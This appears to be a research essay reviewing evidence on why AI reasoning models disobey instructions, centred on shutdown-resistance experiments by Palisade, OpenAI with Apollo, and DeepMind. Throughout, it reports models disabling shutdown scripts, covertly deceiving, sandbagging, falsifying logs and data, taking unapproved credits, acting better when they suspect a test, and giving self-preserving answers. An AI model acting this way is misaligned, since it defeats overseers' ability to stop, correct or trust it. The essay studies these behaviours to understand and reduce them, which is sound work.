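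The researchers counted covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Covert actions overlap with noncompliance, but a model can openly break an instruction without hiding anything. They tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built independently of the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

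The drop was much smaller in an internal OpenAI test based on realistic ChatGPT conversations, in which a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a roughly twofold reduction, whereas the reduction in the constructed scenarios was roughly thirtyfold. OpenAI measured deception differently in this test, so the two results can't be compared directly, but the size of the difference suggests that the constructed scenarios overstate the training's effect.

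The team then gave o4-mini more capabilities-focused RL after its anti-scheming training. On Sandbagging QA, the model sandbagged in 0 of 600 samples before the extra RL and in 14 of 600 (2.3%) after it. If the extra RL had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 experiments. None of the 14 samples mentioned the anti-scheming rules. In many of them, the model tried to work out how the evaluation would score it, and often seemed to conclude, mistakenly, that the developers wanted a low score.

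A classifier also found more reasoning of this kind after the extra RL. The increase was 12 percentage points on Sandbagging QA, and the average increase across the tests was smaller but statistically significant. The team left this analysis out of the final paper because they hadn't had time to check it thoroughly. One of the researchers has said this is probably not the full explanation.

These experiments support both explanations. Two versions of o3 with the same capabilities training but different safety training took covert actions at very different rates, which favours the safety-training explanation. Two versions of o4-mini with the same anti-scheming training but different amounts of RL also behaved differently, which favours Palisade's explanation. The two kinds of training seem to push in opposite directions, so a released model's behaviour depends on how much of each it had and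 in what order.

Support for Palisade's side is weaker, because it rests on 14 samples from one test of one model. Sandbagging also returned only to a low level, and since the model apparently misread what its developers wanted, some of it may not have been defiance. Even so, the experiment is one of the few public cases where researchers added ordinary capabilities training to a model that was behaving well and saw part of the good behaviour disappear. Khursheed and colleagues saw a much stronger reversal in gpt-oss-20b, but they had deliberately rewarded it for breaking its rules.

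### Developers before users

The safety training closest to Palisade's test teaches a model which instructions to follow when they conflict. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) argued that models were vulnerable partly because they often treated a developer's system prompt as no more important than text from an untrusted user. OpenAI taught o1 to put system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages, and has since added text returned by tools, such as a web page, at the bottom. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. For example, if a developer sets up a maths tutor that must not give away answers, the model should withhold them even when a student begs for the solution.

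OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini on examples of such conflicts. Its *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports that o3 followed the developer over the user in 86% of test conflicts, compared with 77% for o1 and 75% for o4-mini. The tests were conversations like the one with the maths tutor, or attempts to make the model reveal a password. None involved an agent that had to leave a task unfinished.

With this training, a model should be more likely to obey a shutdown instruction when it comes from the developer. Palisade tested this by moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt. The OpenAI models it tested instead disabled the shutdown script more often, and Palisade found no explanation.

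When the instruction was in the user's message, the models often claimed to have ignored it because the developer's instructions took priority. Palisade considers this a likely rationalisation, though it resembles a correct use of the hierarchy, because a model with that motive should have complied once the instruction moved to the developer's message. Apparently, the models had learned to describe the hierarchy but not to apply it to shutdown instructions.

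The cause doesn't seem to be a weak grasp of the instruction hierarchy in general. o3 scored higher than o4-mini on conflicts between developer and user, but it disobeyed Palisade's shutdown instruction more often. The contrast is starker for Astra, which resists attempts to override higher-ranking messages 99.99% of the time but still tried to get round a warning in 19% of OpenAI's workplace tests. Hierarchy scores measure whether a model picks the right message in a conversation, so they are weak evidence of whether an agent will stop when a rule blocks its task.

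OpenAI has also taught the hierarchy with outcome-based RL. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training tasks in which a higher-ranking message contains a simple instruction, such as to answer only "Yes" or "No", and a lower-ranking message is meant to make the model break it. A short program checks whether the answer complies. After this training, GPT-5 Mini followed the developer over the user in 95% of test conflicts, up from 83%, and the system message over the user in 95%, up from 84%. The rate for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

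So RL that rewards only a checkable result can make a model more obedient if that result is obedience. This is consistent with the earlier calculation about the forbidden file, but not with the idea that outcome-based RL inherently makes models disobedient. However, GPT-5 Mini did worse in chat comparisons with o1 after the training, winning 66% of them, down from 71%. OpenAI also warns that models tend to learn shortcuts in this kind of training, such as refusing harmless requests. It therefore designed the tasks so that no simple trick would score well on all of them.

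### Obeying, or recognising a test

The most important shortcut here is learning to recognize safety tests. If safety training rewards good behavior in scenarios that resemble tests, a model that behaves well only when it notices the resemblance gets the same reward as one that always behaves well. A low rate of misconduct in later tests could therefore come from either model.

OpenAI and Apollo found direct evidence that models behave differently when they recognize that they are being evaluated. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being evaluated from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such remarks. The anti-scheming training also made models more aware of being evaluated, so part of the measured improvement could disappear in real use. That might be why deception fell by only about half in the realistic conversations. But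 capabilities-focused RL also raises evaluation awareness, so it can make a model look better behaved in tests than it is.

Could recognition explain the whole fall in o3's rate? Let $u$ be the rate of covert actions when the model doesn't suspect a test, let $a$ be the share of runs in which it does, and suppose it never misbehaves when it suspects one. The measured rate is then

$$m = (1-a)\,u$$

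Before the training, $m$ was 13%, so $u$ was at least 13%. If the training left $u$ unchanged, a measured rate of 0.4% requires $1-a$ to be at most 0.4/13, or about 3%, so o3 would have to suspect a test in at least 97% of runs. At its late checkpoint, it voiced this suspicion in only 20.6% of samples. Recognition could explain the whole drop only if o3 almost always suspected a test but seldom wrote this down, so the training probably reduced covert actions somewhat even when o3 suspected nothing.

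Astra's results are similarly mixed. OpenAI replayed past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write the next turn. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol across all tasks and 57% fewer after excluding those in which either model showed such awareness. This counts against test recognition as the main cause of Astra's advantage. However, OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and less often includes incriminating information in it, so reasoning that doesn't mention a test is weaker evidence that Astra hasn't noticed one.

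Apollo tested Astra for three days before release. In one simulation, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

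Anthropic's experiments show that training on test-like scenarios can make test results misleading. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines to misbehave in situations much like those in the tests. Misalignment in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. But training on such scenarios did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on scenarios of this kind, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

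This needn't mean that the models recognised the tests, because learning to behave well in only a narrow range of situations would give the same result. The conversations about users' dilemmas are better evidence of real improvement. They contained no scenario in which the AI could misbehave, yet the model trained on them did better in both the tests and an audit, which test recognition is unlikely to explain. But no training method covers every situation, and Anthropic found new kinds of harmful behaviour in its 2026 simulations after reporting substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

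### Was there a drive to train away?

A model that obeys every shutdown instruction may never have had a drive to push past obstacles, or safety training may have removed one. The first would mean that its developer's RL didn't create the drive, while the second would mean that outcome-based RL can create it even in models that look obedient. Tests of released models can't show which happened. For example, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophy paper, suggests that the results for twelve models, most of those in Palisade's fuller study, could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. That is a fair reading of how the models behave now, but it doesn't explain how they came to behave that way.

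Checkpoints from before safety training could separate the two possibilities:

| Experiment | If RL never created the drive | If safety training removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown test on a checkpoint from just before safety training | Obeys | Often interferes |
| More ordinary capabilities RL on the released model | Still obeys | Interference may return quickly |
| Shutdown during realistic work, with no sign of a test | Obeys | Interferes if the model only learned to recognise tests |

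The second experiment needs a comparison model that never had the drive, because enough RL of the wrong kind could teach any model to interfere. The result would suggest a surviving drive only if interference returned faster than it developed in the comparison model. OpenAI and Apollo's extra training of o4-mini resembles this experiment, but it had no such comparison model, and it measured sandbagging rather than whether the model obeyed an instruction to stop.

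The evidence suggests that later training reduced o3's tendency to misbehave. Its last capabilities checkpoint falsified logs in 95.2% of samples and followed hints about reward over clear instructions, and the released model did both less often. Comparable evidence is missing for Claude, because the four versions that Kutasov and colleagues compared had been through only harmlessness RL. Anthropic could provide it by running Palisade's test on a Claude checkpoint that had finished its capabilities-focused RL but not its safety training. If that checkpoint interfered as often as o3, safety training would explain why Claude obeys and o3 sometimes doesn't. If it obeyed, the difference would have to come from earlier in training, possibly from the tasks and graders that Anthropic used in the RL.

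## Could greater ability or longer reasoning explain the gap?

Early and late RL checkpoints differ in ability as well as in the behavior their rewards reinforced. Released models also differ in ability, which can affect measured noncompliance because a model that can't find a shutdown script can't disable it. A gap in noncompliance may therefore partly reflect a difference in ability. Longer reasoning is a separate possible explanation, because users can change how long a trained model reasons.

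### Noticing, being able and choosing

To break a rule for the sake of a task, a model must notice that the two conflict, be able to carry out the forbidden act, and choose to do it. Let $n$ be the share of runs in which it notices, $a$ the share of those in which it could act, and $w$ the share of those in which it chooses to. The measured rate is

$$r = n \times a \times w$$

Suppose two models are equally willing to break a rule. The numbers are invented.

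| Model | Notices | Can act | Chooses to | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Stronger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40.5% |

Both models break the rule in half of the runs where they have a real choice, but the stronger model breaks it almost seven times as often overall. A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that training had made the stronger model far less obedient.

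Accidental violations have the opposite effect and narrow the gap. If a model that misses the conflict breaks the rule by mistake 20% of the time, the weaker model's rate rises by 14 points to 20% and the stronger model's by 2 points to 42.5%. A test that checks only the final state of the files wrongly counts these errors as noncompliance.

Greater ability can also reduce the incentive to break rules, because a more able model finishes more tasks honestly and so loses less by obeying a rule against a shortcut. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, usually special-cased a coding test only after several honest attempts had failed.

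### Correcting for ability

To correct for this, researchers can lift the rule, ask the model to perform the act in the same environment, and record how often it succeeds. They can then count only the runs in which the model noticed the conflict. In the example, the weaker model notices the conflict in 30 of 100 runs and breaks the rule in 6 of those, or 20%. The stronger model notices it in 90 and breaks the rule in 40.5, or 45%. Dividing these violation rates by the models' success rates without the rule, 0.4 and 0.9, gives 50% for both.

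Noticing a rule is the harder part to measure, because a model can do so without writing anything about it, and some developers hide the chain of thought. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that existing tests often confuse a model's propensities with its capabilities when the situations vary in difficulty.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closest to the full correction. It tested ten models on seven command-line tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without approval. Programs recorded separately whether the model finished the task and whether it used the shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut, while Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in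 16.7%. Lack of skill at the tasks can't explain much of this difference, because the models finished the task in 98.9% of valid runs when the official route was open.

Each task had eight versions. The table covers four of them, with 210 runs each. The last two counts are calculated from the reported differences between versions.

| Shortcut | Official route | Runs that used the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
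| Forbidden | Open | 4 |
| Forbidden | Blocked | 37 |
| Permitted and useful | Open | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | Open | 1 |

The permitted versions are not a true test of ability, because a model that can finish by the official route has little reason to use the shortcut. Of the 86 shortcuts the researchers counted, 18 were taken in these versions and so broke no rule.

The researchers audited all 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the model took the shortcut to complete its task. In 69 of those, it had opened the policy, or another document stating the limit, before it acted. Their main count was not limited to such runs, and a model that opens a document may still miss the rule. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on blocked tasks, a policy reminder cut the number of runs with shortcuts from 13 of 18 to 4 of 18. The reminder may have made the models notice the rule or made them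 less willing to break it. Either way, much of the behaviour depended on how prominent the rule was.

Other tests provide evidence that models sometimes notice they are breaking the rules. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models playing games sometimes acknowledged the rules in their reasoning and dismissed legitimate moves before cheating. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again in the same run. This behavior is hard to attribute to clumsiness, but selected transcripts can't show how common deliberate cheating is.

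Palisade's test includes a rough check of ability. Without the instruction to allow shutdown, o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs, so it could notice the shutdown and act on it at least about that often. With the instruction, it interfered 7 times. If the instruction did not change its ability, o3 disobeyed in at most about 9% of the runs in which it could have. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never interfered in either version, so the test doesn't show whether they could. Asking them to disable the script would settle this, and they could almost certainly make such a simple edit.

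### More thinking at the time of use

Palisade ran most of its tests at OpenAI's default "medium" reasoning effort. When it switched to "high", most models interfered with the shutdown about as often as before, although Palisade had expected them to follow instructions better. The rate for o4-mini more than doubled, and Palisade had no good explanation for the increase. If o4-mini started near the 1 in 100 it showed in the original test, a doubling could easily be due to chance.

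A broader test found a small effect. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how often models take unintended actions that score well. In one of their eight settings, a sales agent that has missed its quota can log an invalid sale to reach it. All six models they compared gamed the task more often at high reasoning effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three. The effect was strongest for OpenAI's models.

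The two Claude models in that comparison gamed their tasks most, or jointly most, with no reasoning. Whether more reasoning increased or reduced gaming also varied between settings. With more reasoning, the Claude models logged invalid sales less often, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged them more often. A single effect of longer thinking would not produce this pattern, but more thinking gives a model time both to find an exploit and to reconsider using it.

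Models' answers to questions about shutdown can also change with longer reasoning, but these changes don't match how the models behave. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Yet in Palisade's test, o3 interfered with shutdown and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Claude's longer answers also often expressed doubt about whether its stated preference was real.

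### The same model with thinking on and off

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off is cleaner than comparing different models, because the weights stay the same. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, did this on IFEval, the test of simple, checkable instructions. With thinking on, pass rates fell by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points for five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They rose by 1.48 to 3.33 points for three of Tencent's four Hunyuan models and did not change for the other.

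Although these averages are small, between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse for Qwen3. Thinking helped with instructions that require counting or coordinating parts of an answer, but it hurt with those that depend on exact local form, where one stray punctuation mark means failure. Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split partly reflects his sorting, but it held in the same direction for all four Hunyuan models. Longer answers caused much of the drop on exact-form instructions, which was 8.5 points overall but only 1.8 points when he compared answers whose lengths differed by no more than 20%.

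Other explanations for such failures also hold that the model loses track of the instruction. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li and colleagues measured how much attention models pay to the words of a constraint, and they suggest that reasoning draws attention away from those words. Fu and colleagues suggest that models fail because a long chain of thought separates the request from the answer. When they repeated the constraint at the end of the chain of thought, models followed it more often, though their mathematical accuracy fell modestly. In the formula, longer reasoning can lower $n$, which is more likely to cause errors than defiance.

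Tests with harmful requests show larger effects, but the direction varies. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports a misalignment rate of 30.21% for Qwen3-32B with thinking on and 4.52% with it off. All four Qwen3 models in the paper did worse with thinking on. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models less safe but mid-sized ones safer. These results are also a poor guide to noncompliance, since a model that answers a harmful request is doing what its user asked.

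What a model has learned to think about seems to matter more than whether it thinks. *SIGMA* (2026) trains models to reason about a written specification of how they should behave, and switching thinking off at test time removed part of the improvement. With thinking off, every model also scored lower on InstrumentalEval, a test of whether models pursue instrumental goals, but only because the models refused more often. A model that refuses the test may still pursue such goals, so this raw rate also needs correcting for refusals.

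### Reasoning learned by imitation

Like DeepSeek's distilled models, Qwen3-8B learned to reason by imitation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that it skipped every RL stage and learned from the outputs of a much larger Qwen3 model that had been through RL. Qwen3-8B therefore had no outcome-based RL of its own, yet it still scored slightly lower on IFEval with thinking on. This fits Fu and colleagues' training experiment, in which imitation harmed instruction-following. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that imitation can also weaken safety training, whether or not the resulting models were thinking.

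The results differ for specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models from before and after RL for reasoning, and in every pair the later model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. In three pairs the earlier model is a conventional one, so the later model differs in both reasoning style and RL. The earlier model in the fourth pair is a version of OLMo 3 that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Further training with RL and direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, raised its gaming rate by 32%, the smallest increase of the four.

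This suggests that RL adds something beyond the habit of writing long reasoning. The preference training could also be responsible. The starting model may also have learned to game from its RL-trained teachers, which would make the increase look smaller. During o3's training, metagaming rose in one test while reasoning length stayed about the same, which also suggests that reasoning length isn't the whole cause.

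Greater ability explains some of the increase across the four pairs. Before RL, some models made too little progress in the more complicated settings to be able to game them. On average, the gaming rate rose by 301% in the coding settings, where an exploit takes some skill, and by 43% in the others, several of which require only a choice between given options. The 43% is the better estimate of a change in willingness, but it doesn't measure noncompliance, because the standard prompts did not forbid the exploits. When the researchers forbade them, most models gamed their tasks less, and invalid sales fell to almost zero.

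### Self-preservation before reasoning models

Language models gave answers that favored keeping themselves running well before developers trained them with outcome-based RL for reasoning. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic asked models questions such as how they felt about a planned overhaul that would turn off their processes. Evan Hubinger, a co-author, reports that models with only pretraining already tended to choose self-preserving answers, and that larger models did so more often. Training on human preferences strengthened the tendency. The preference-trained model often gave the reason that shutdown would stop it from being helpful.

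So a model can argue against its own shutdown without checkable rewards or long reasoning. The researchers thought models learned to argue this way from human-written text. But they measured only what models said, and the tendency did not predict action in the later case of Claude Sonnet 4.

Later tests of what models do have given mixed results. Palisade warned models that they would "never run again" after the shutdown, and every model it tested this way interfered with the shutdown more often. Palisade considers the scenario unrealistic and suspects that the models recognised it as fiction. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no such effect in more ordinary work. Adding an existential threat to a task whose stakes were already critical lowered the shortcut rate by 0.5 points, whereas blocking the official route raised it by 15.7 points. In those tasks, the models seem to have broken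 rules to finish the job rather than to survive.

### How much can ability explain?

Ability probably explains part of the gap between conventional and reasoning models. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench's tasks of repairing real software. This is partly because the benchmark counts a model as honest if it tries to cheat and fails. Lack of skill may also partly explain why Llama 4 Maverick, a conventional model, had a fairly low rate of misaligned runs on ODCV-Bench. Its runs that weren't counted as misaligned must have averaged at least 1.0 on the 0-to-5 severity scale to produce its overall average of 1.68, and the low end of that scale includes negligence. For GPT-5.5, those runs averaged at most about 0.1. GPT-5.5 mostly either behaved well or clearly broke a constraint, while Llama's behavior was often somewhere in between.

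Li, Fung and colleagues collected models' self-assessments for ODCV-Bench. As a crude correction, the last column uses them to count only violations that the model itself rated as unethical.

| Model | Misaligned runs | Misaligned and recognised |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 28.8% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 17.5% |
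| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 38.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 59.0% |

In both pairs from the same family, the larger model recognised more of its violations. The correction doubles the gap between the two gpt-oss models and removes most of the gap between the two Qwen models, so differences in ability can distort comparisons within a family in either direction. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remain the two worst after the correction. The models judged their violations only afterwards, and the researchers found that recognition was not consistently related to general capability.

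Ability can't explain why some of the most capable models rarely break rules. Claude Opus 4.7 had no misaligned runs across ODCV-Bench's 40 scenarios, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 8.8%. Grok 4.20's measured rate was 62.8%, and its willingness must be at least that high because $n$ and $a$ can't exceed 1. If Claude were equally willing, it could have both noticed the conflict and been able to act in at most 14% of runs, which is implausible for a model that can do the same office work.

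In individual runs, models made different choices when they faced the same block. In a blocked version of the cloud-budget task, GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, found that it was 500 credits short and took them from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Ability may explain more of the change in noncompliance over time than of how current models rank. Early chatbots had few chances to override anything, so even if models' willingness to break rules stayed constant, it would have become visible as they learned to use computers. Where RL taught models those skills, it would have raised measured noncompliance without making them more willing to disobey.

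## Could unclear instructions explain the gap?

A model's willingness to break a rule is hard to measure when its instructions conflict. In Palisade's test, allowing the shutdown meant leaving the maths problems unfinished, so in the 7% of runs in which o3 interfered, it may have misjudged which instruction mattered more to the user.

Every model in a test gets the same prompt, so unclear wording can explain a gap between two models only if they respond to it differently. Let $q$ be the share of runs in which a model is unsure which instruction comes first, $t$ the share of those in which it then puts the task first, and $k$ the share of the remaining runs in which it overrides the instruction anyway. The measured rate is

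$$r = q\,t + (1-q)\,k$$

If o3 never overrides an order it has understood ($k = 0$) and is unsure in half of its runs ($q = 0.5$), its 7% rate would mean that it put the task first in 14% of the unclear runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 0%, would have either found the same wording clearer or followed the order when unsure. Clearer wording lowers $q$, so the rate that remains under very clear wording is evidence about $k$.

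### DeepMind's version of the shutdown test

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt Palisade's test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model requests maths problems one at a time and submits all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a message that the model's next request will shut the machine down, so obeying means losing the work it has already done.

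DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if Gemini made that next request immediately. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so a model that looked around the file system and then let the shutdown happen would pass Palisade's test but fail DeepMind's. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs with no instruction about shutdown, in 84% when told to comply, and in 100% when also told to put shutdown above every other instruction. The 84% doesn't contradict Palisade's finding that the same model always obeyed, because the two groups counted different things.

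Gemini's reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. A second copy of Gemini classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample of its classifications. The classifier found this possibility in 33% of failed runs without an instruction and 89% of failed runs with one. The table converts these percentages into approximate numbers of runs.

| Prompt | Complied at once | Failed, and doubted the notice | Failed without voicing doubt |
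|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 70 | 310 | 620 |
| Instruction to comply | 840 | 140 | 20 |
| Shutdown takes priority | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The plain instruction removed nearly all the failures in which Gemini voiced no doubt, but only about half of those in which it did. In most of the remaining failures, Gemini suspected a puzzle. That suspicion may not have caused them, since the percentages cover only failed runs and Gemini may have suspected a puzzle in many runs where it obeyed. In every failure under the plain instruction, Gemini's reasoning also mentioned the need to finish the task or at least save its progress.

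Besides ranking shutdown first, the final wording told Gemini to keep requesting the next problem. The researchers added this because the model sometimes did nothing, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. DeepMind's measure counts doing nothing as a failure, so part of the rise from 84% to 100% could come from clarifying how to comply rather than from ranking shutdown first.

DeepMind then gave the same wording to o3 and o4-mini, partly to check that it hadn't tailored the prompt to Gemini. Neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 samples. A true rate above about 0.6% would probably have produced at least one attempt, so o3's $k$ is very small under this wording.

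In a control experiment, the shutdown instruction arrived only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, over 1,000 runs for Gemini and 500 each for the OpenAI models. This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, which would persist after the maths was done, but not against a drive to finish tasks, since the tasks were already finished. DeepMind was mainly testing the first idea, while Palisade's hypothesis about training concerns the second. A Palisade researcher has since written that the two groups agree on this point, and that Palisade never attributed the behaviour to a general survival motive.

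### Palisade's clearer prompts

After readers objected that its instructions conflicted, Palisade tried four clearer wordings. The first told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". The second made shutdown a formal exception to the task, and the third added capital letters and the words "YOU MUST". The fourth added that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

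Clearer wording reduced interference, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still interfered. For example, codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of tests although the prompt told it to allow shutdown even with the task unfinished. In Palisade's first test, which used a vaguer instruction, its rate was 12%. The clearer wording probably didn't cause the rise, because Palisade had also made several small changes to the set-up that increased interference. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt had the largest effect.

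The 47% is therefore a poor measure of the effect of clearer wording. Still, the figure is hard to attribute to a misunderstanding about priority, because an instruction to stop with the task unfinished already makes clear which instruction takes priority.

DeepMind attributes the disagreement to wording. When it ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, models complied less than they did with DeepMind's prompts. DeepMind thinks that models are sensitive, perhaps overly so, to the wording of instructions, and that the test is too noisy to reveal a mild preference for staying on.

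A small replication supports the claim about wording. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a one-week project in which a participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini, 100 times per prompt, using Palisade's more lenient measure. When told to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished, o4-mini interfered in about 15% of runs (95% interval 8% to 22%), but it never interfered when the prompts were modelled on DeepMind's. So DeepMind's wording also works in Palisade's environment, at least for this model. Because the participant rewrote the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, the result doesn't show which change mattered. Zero in 100 runs is also compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%.

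*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports figures from Palisade's later and larger study, in which xAI's Grok 4 needed stronger wording than o3 or GPT-5. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, the three models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction in the user's message cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. The wording about "literally any other instruction" reduced this to 2%.

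Grok 4's results are evidence against the idea that the instructions just didn't make clear which order took priority. The second wording specifies this, but it made almost no difference to Grok 4's behavior. A much more forceful order worked, whereas GPT-5 and o3 obeyed the vaguer order almost every time.

The pattern also appears outside maths problems in a terminal. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported that in simulated trials of a robot controlled by a language model, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

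### Awarding points for a shutdown

The commenter who proposed that reasoning models act for an imagined grader tested the idea by rewriting Palisade's prompt. The new prompt described the exercise as a scored task in which the model would earn points for completing the user's problems. If the model received notice of a shutdown, it would then earn points only if the shutdown happened.

In 100 runs per model, o3 and o4-mini (at both medium and high reasoning effort) never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. Codex-mini had disobeyed in 47% of runs under one of Palisade's clearer prompts, so this is a large drop, and it fits the idea of an imagined grader.

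But DeepMind's wording also produced zero for o3 and o4-mini without mentioning points, so clarity alone could explain the results for those two. The commenter had also explained how to submit answers and used the word "task" consistently, after noticing that several models seemed confused by the original set-up. For instance, codex-mini often explored the files as if it had a coding job, but stopped under the new prompt.

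The test was also informal. One commenter ran it on three models from one company, after tuning the prompt on two of them, o4-mini and codex-mini, until they behaved well. Only o3 was not used for tuning. The commenter was unsure what to conclude, and suggested that people may still be learning how to write prompts for models trained this way.

A better test would use three prompts. The first two would state equally clearly how shutdown ranks against the maths, but only one would mention points. The third would rank shutdown first but award points for finishing the maths. A model that acts to please a grader should interfere with shutdown under the third prompt. The experiments on o3's training checkpoints, where the model learned from documents what its grader preferred, come much closer to this design and deserve more weight.

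### Threatening the model's survival

Palisade's warning that a model would "never run again" increased interference in every model that received it. DeepMind added a similar warning to its clarified instructions, telling Gemini that the shutdown would also wipe it and replace it with a newer model, and repeated the warning in the shutdown message. Gemini still complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 samples.

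The commenter added a line similar to Palisade's to the scored prompt. Across the four sets of 100 runs, avoidance rose from 1 case to 4, a difference that chance would often produce.

These results fit together if a threat to survival affects models only when their instructions are unclear. When the prompt ranked shutdown first, the threat had no detectable effect. The models could still have a weak preference for survival, since it wouldn't show up when a strong instruction already keeps interference at zero. Palisade also changed "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down", which reduced interference by o3 but not by the other models. One reader pointed out that the original phrase occurs mostly in stories about AIs that go rogue, so it may prompt a model to act like one.

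### Misreading, or the tendency itself?

In the argument below DeepMind's post, the first critic accepted the results but rejected ambiguity as the explanation for why the models put the task first. The critic argued that Gemini had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, which is the reasoning AI safety researchers worry about. Explicit instructions then outweighed that reasoning. In the critic's view, a sentence in the prompt can suppress one such behaviour in a model that gives explicit instructions a lot of weight, but nobody can list every such behaviour in advance. The critic expects RL on longer tasks to make the reasoning stronger.

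One of DeepMind's researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow tendency from a general one. The narrow tendency is to resist shutdown when it would stop the model's current task. The general one would be a standing inclination toward self-preservation, left behind by RL, that shows up whenever the model has a choice. The researcher argued that instruction following and the narrow tendency fully explain the results, so the results are not evidence for the general one. The critic answered that the narrow tendency is dangerous enough, because a model that concludes in every session that shutdown would hurt its current goal will resist every time, even without a lasting aim.

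By this stage the researcher and the critic agreed about how the models behaved but not about whether people could control them. The researcher thinks that if people can set and rank a model's goals and limits in plain language, the worst outcomes become fairly easy to avoid. The critic doubts that such limits will keep working as models improve. Another reader asked whether a general instruction would have been enough, such as telling the model that its real goal is to obey the user's intent, without mentioning shutdown. The reply was that it would not, because the model doesn't know what the user intends in such an odd situation. If that is right, operators have to foresee each conflict and decide beforehand how to resolve it, which is a serious limitation for agents that work alone for hours.

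Others questioned whether the original instruction was unclear. One commenter compared the situation to a maths quiz where you have agreed to give up your pen if someone comes to take it, so you wouldn't hide it. A DeepMind researcher preferred to compare it to an escape room, where a player is about to take a key and a voice announces that taking it will end the game. Because the problems are trivially easy and the warning is sudden and dramatic, the player would suspect that the warning was part of the game.

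The escape room comparison matches Gemini's reasoning, but it fits less well when the prompt includes an instruction to allow shutdown, because the model then has less excuse for treating the shutdown as part of the puzzle. A model trained heavily on puzzles with checkable answers may also be prone to this misreading, since almost everything in those prompts is there to be used in the solution. Treating a shutdown notice as another obstacle could then be an honest misreading that outcome-based RL helped cause. DeepMind's experiment can't show whether the training contributed, since it varied only the prompt.

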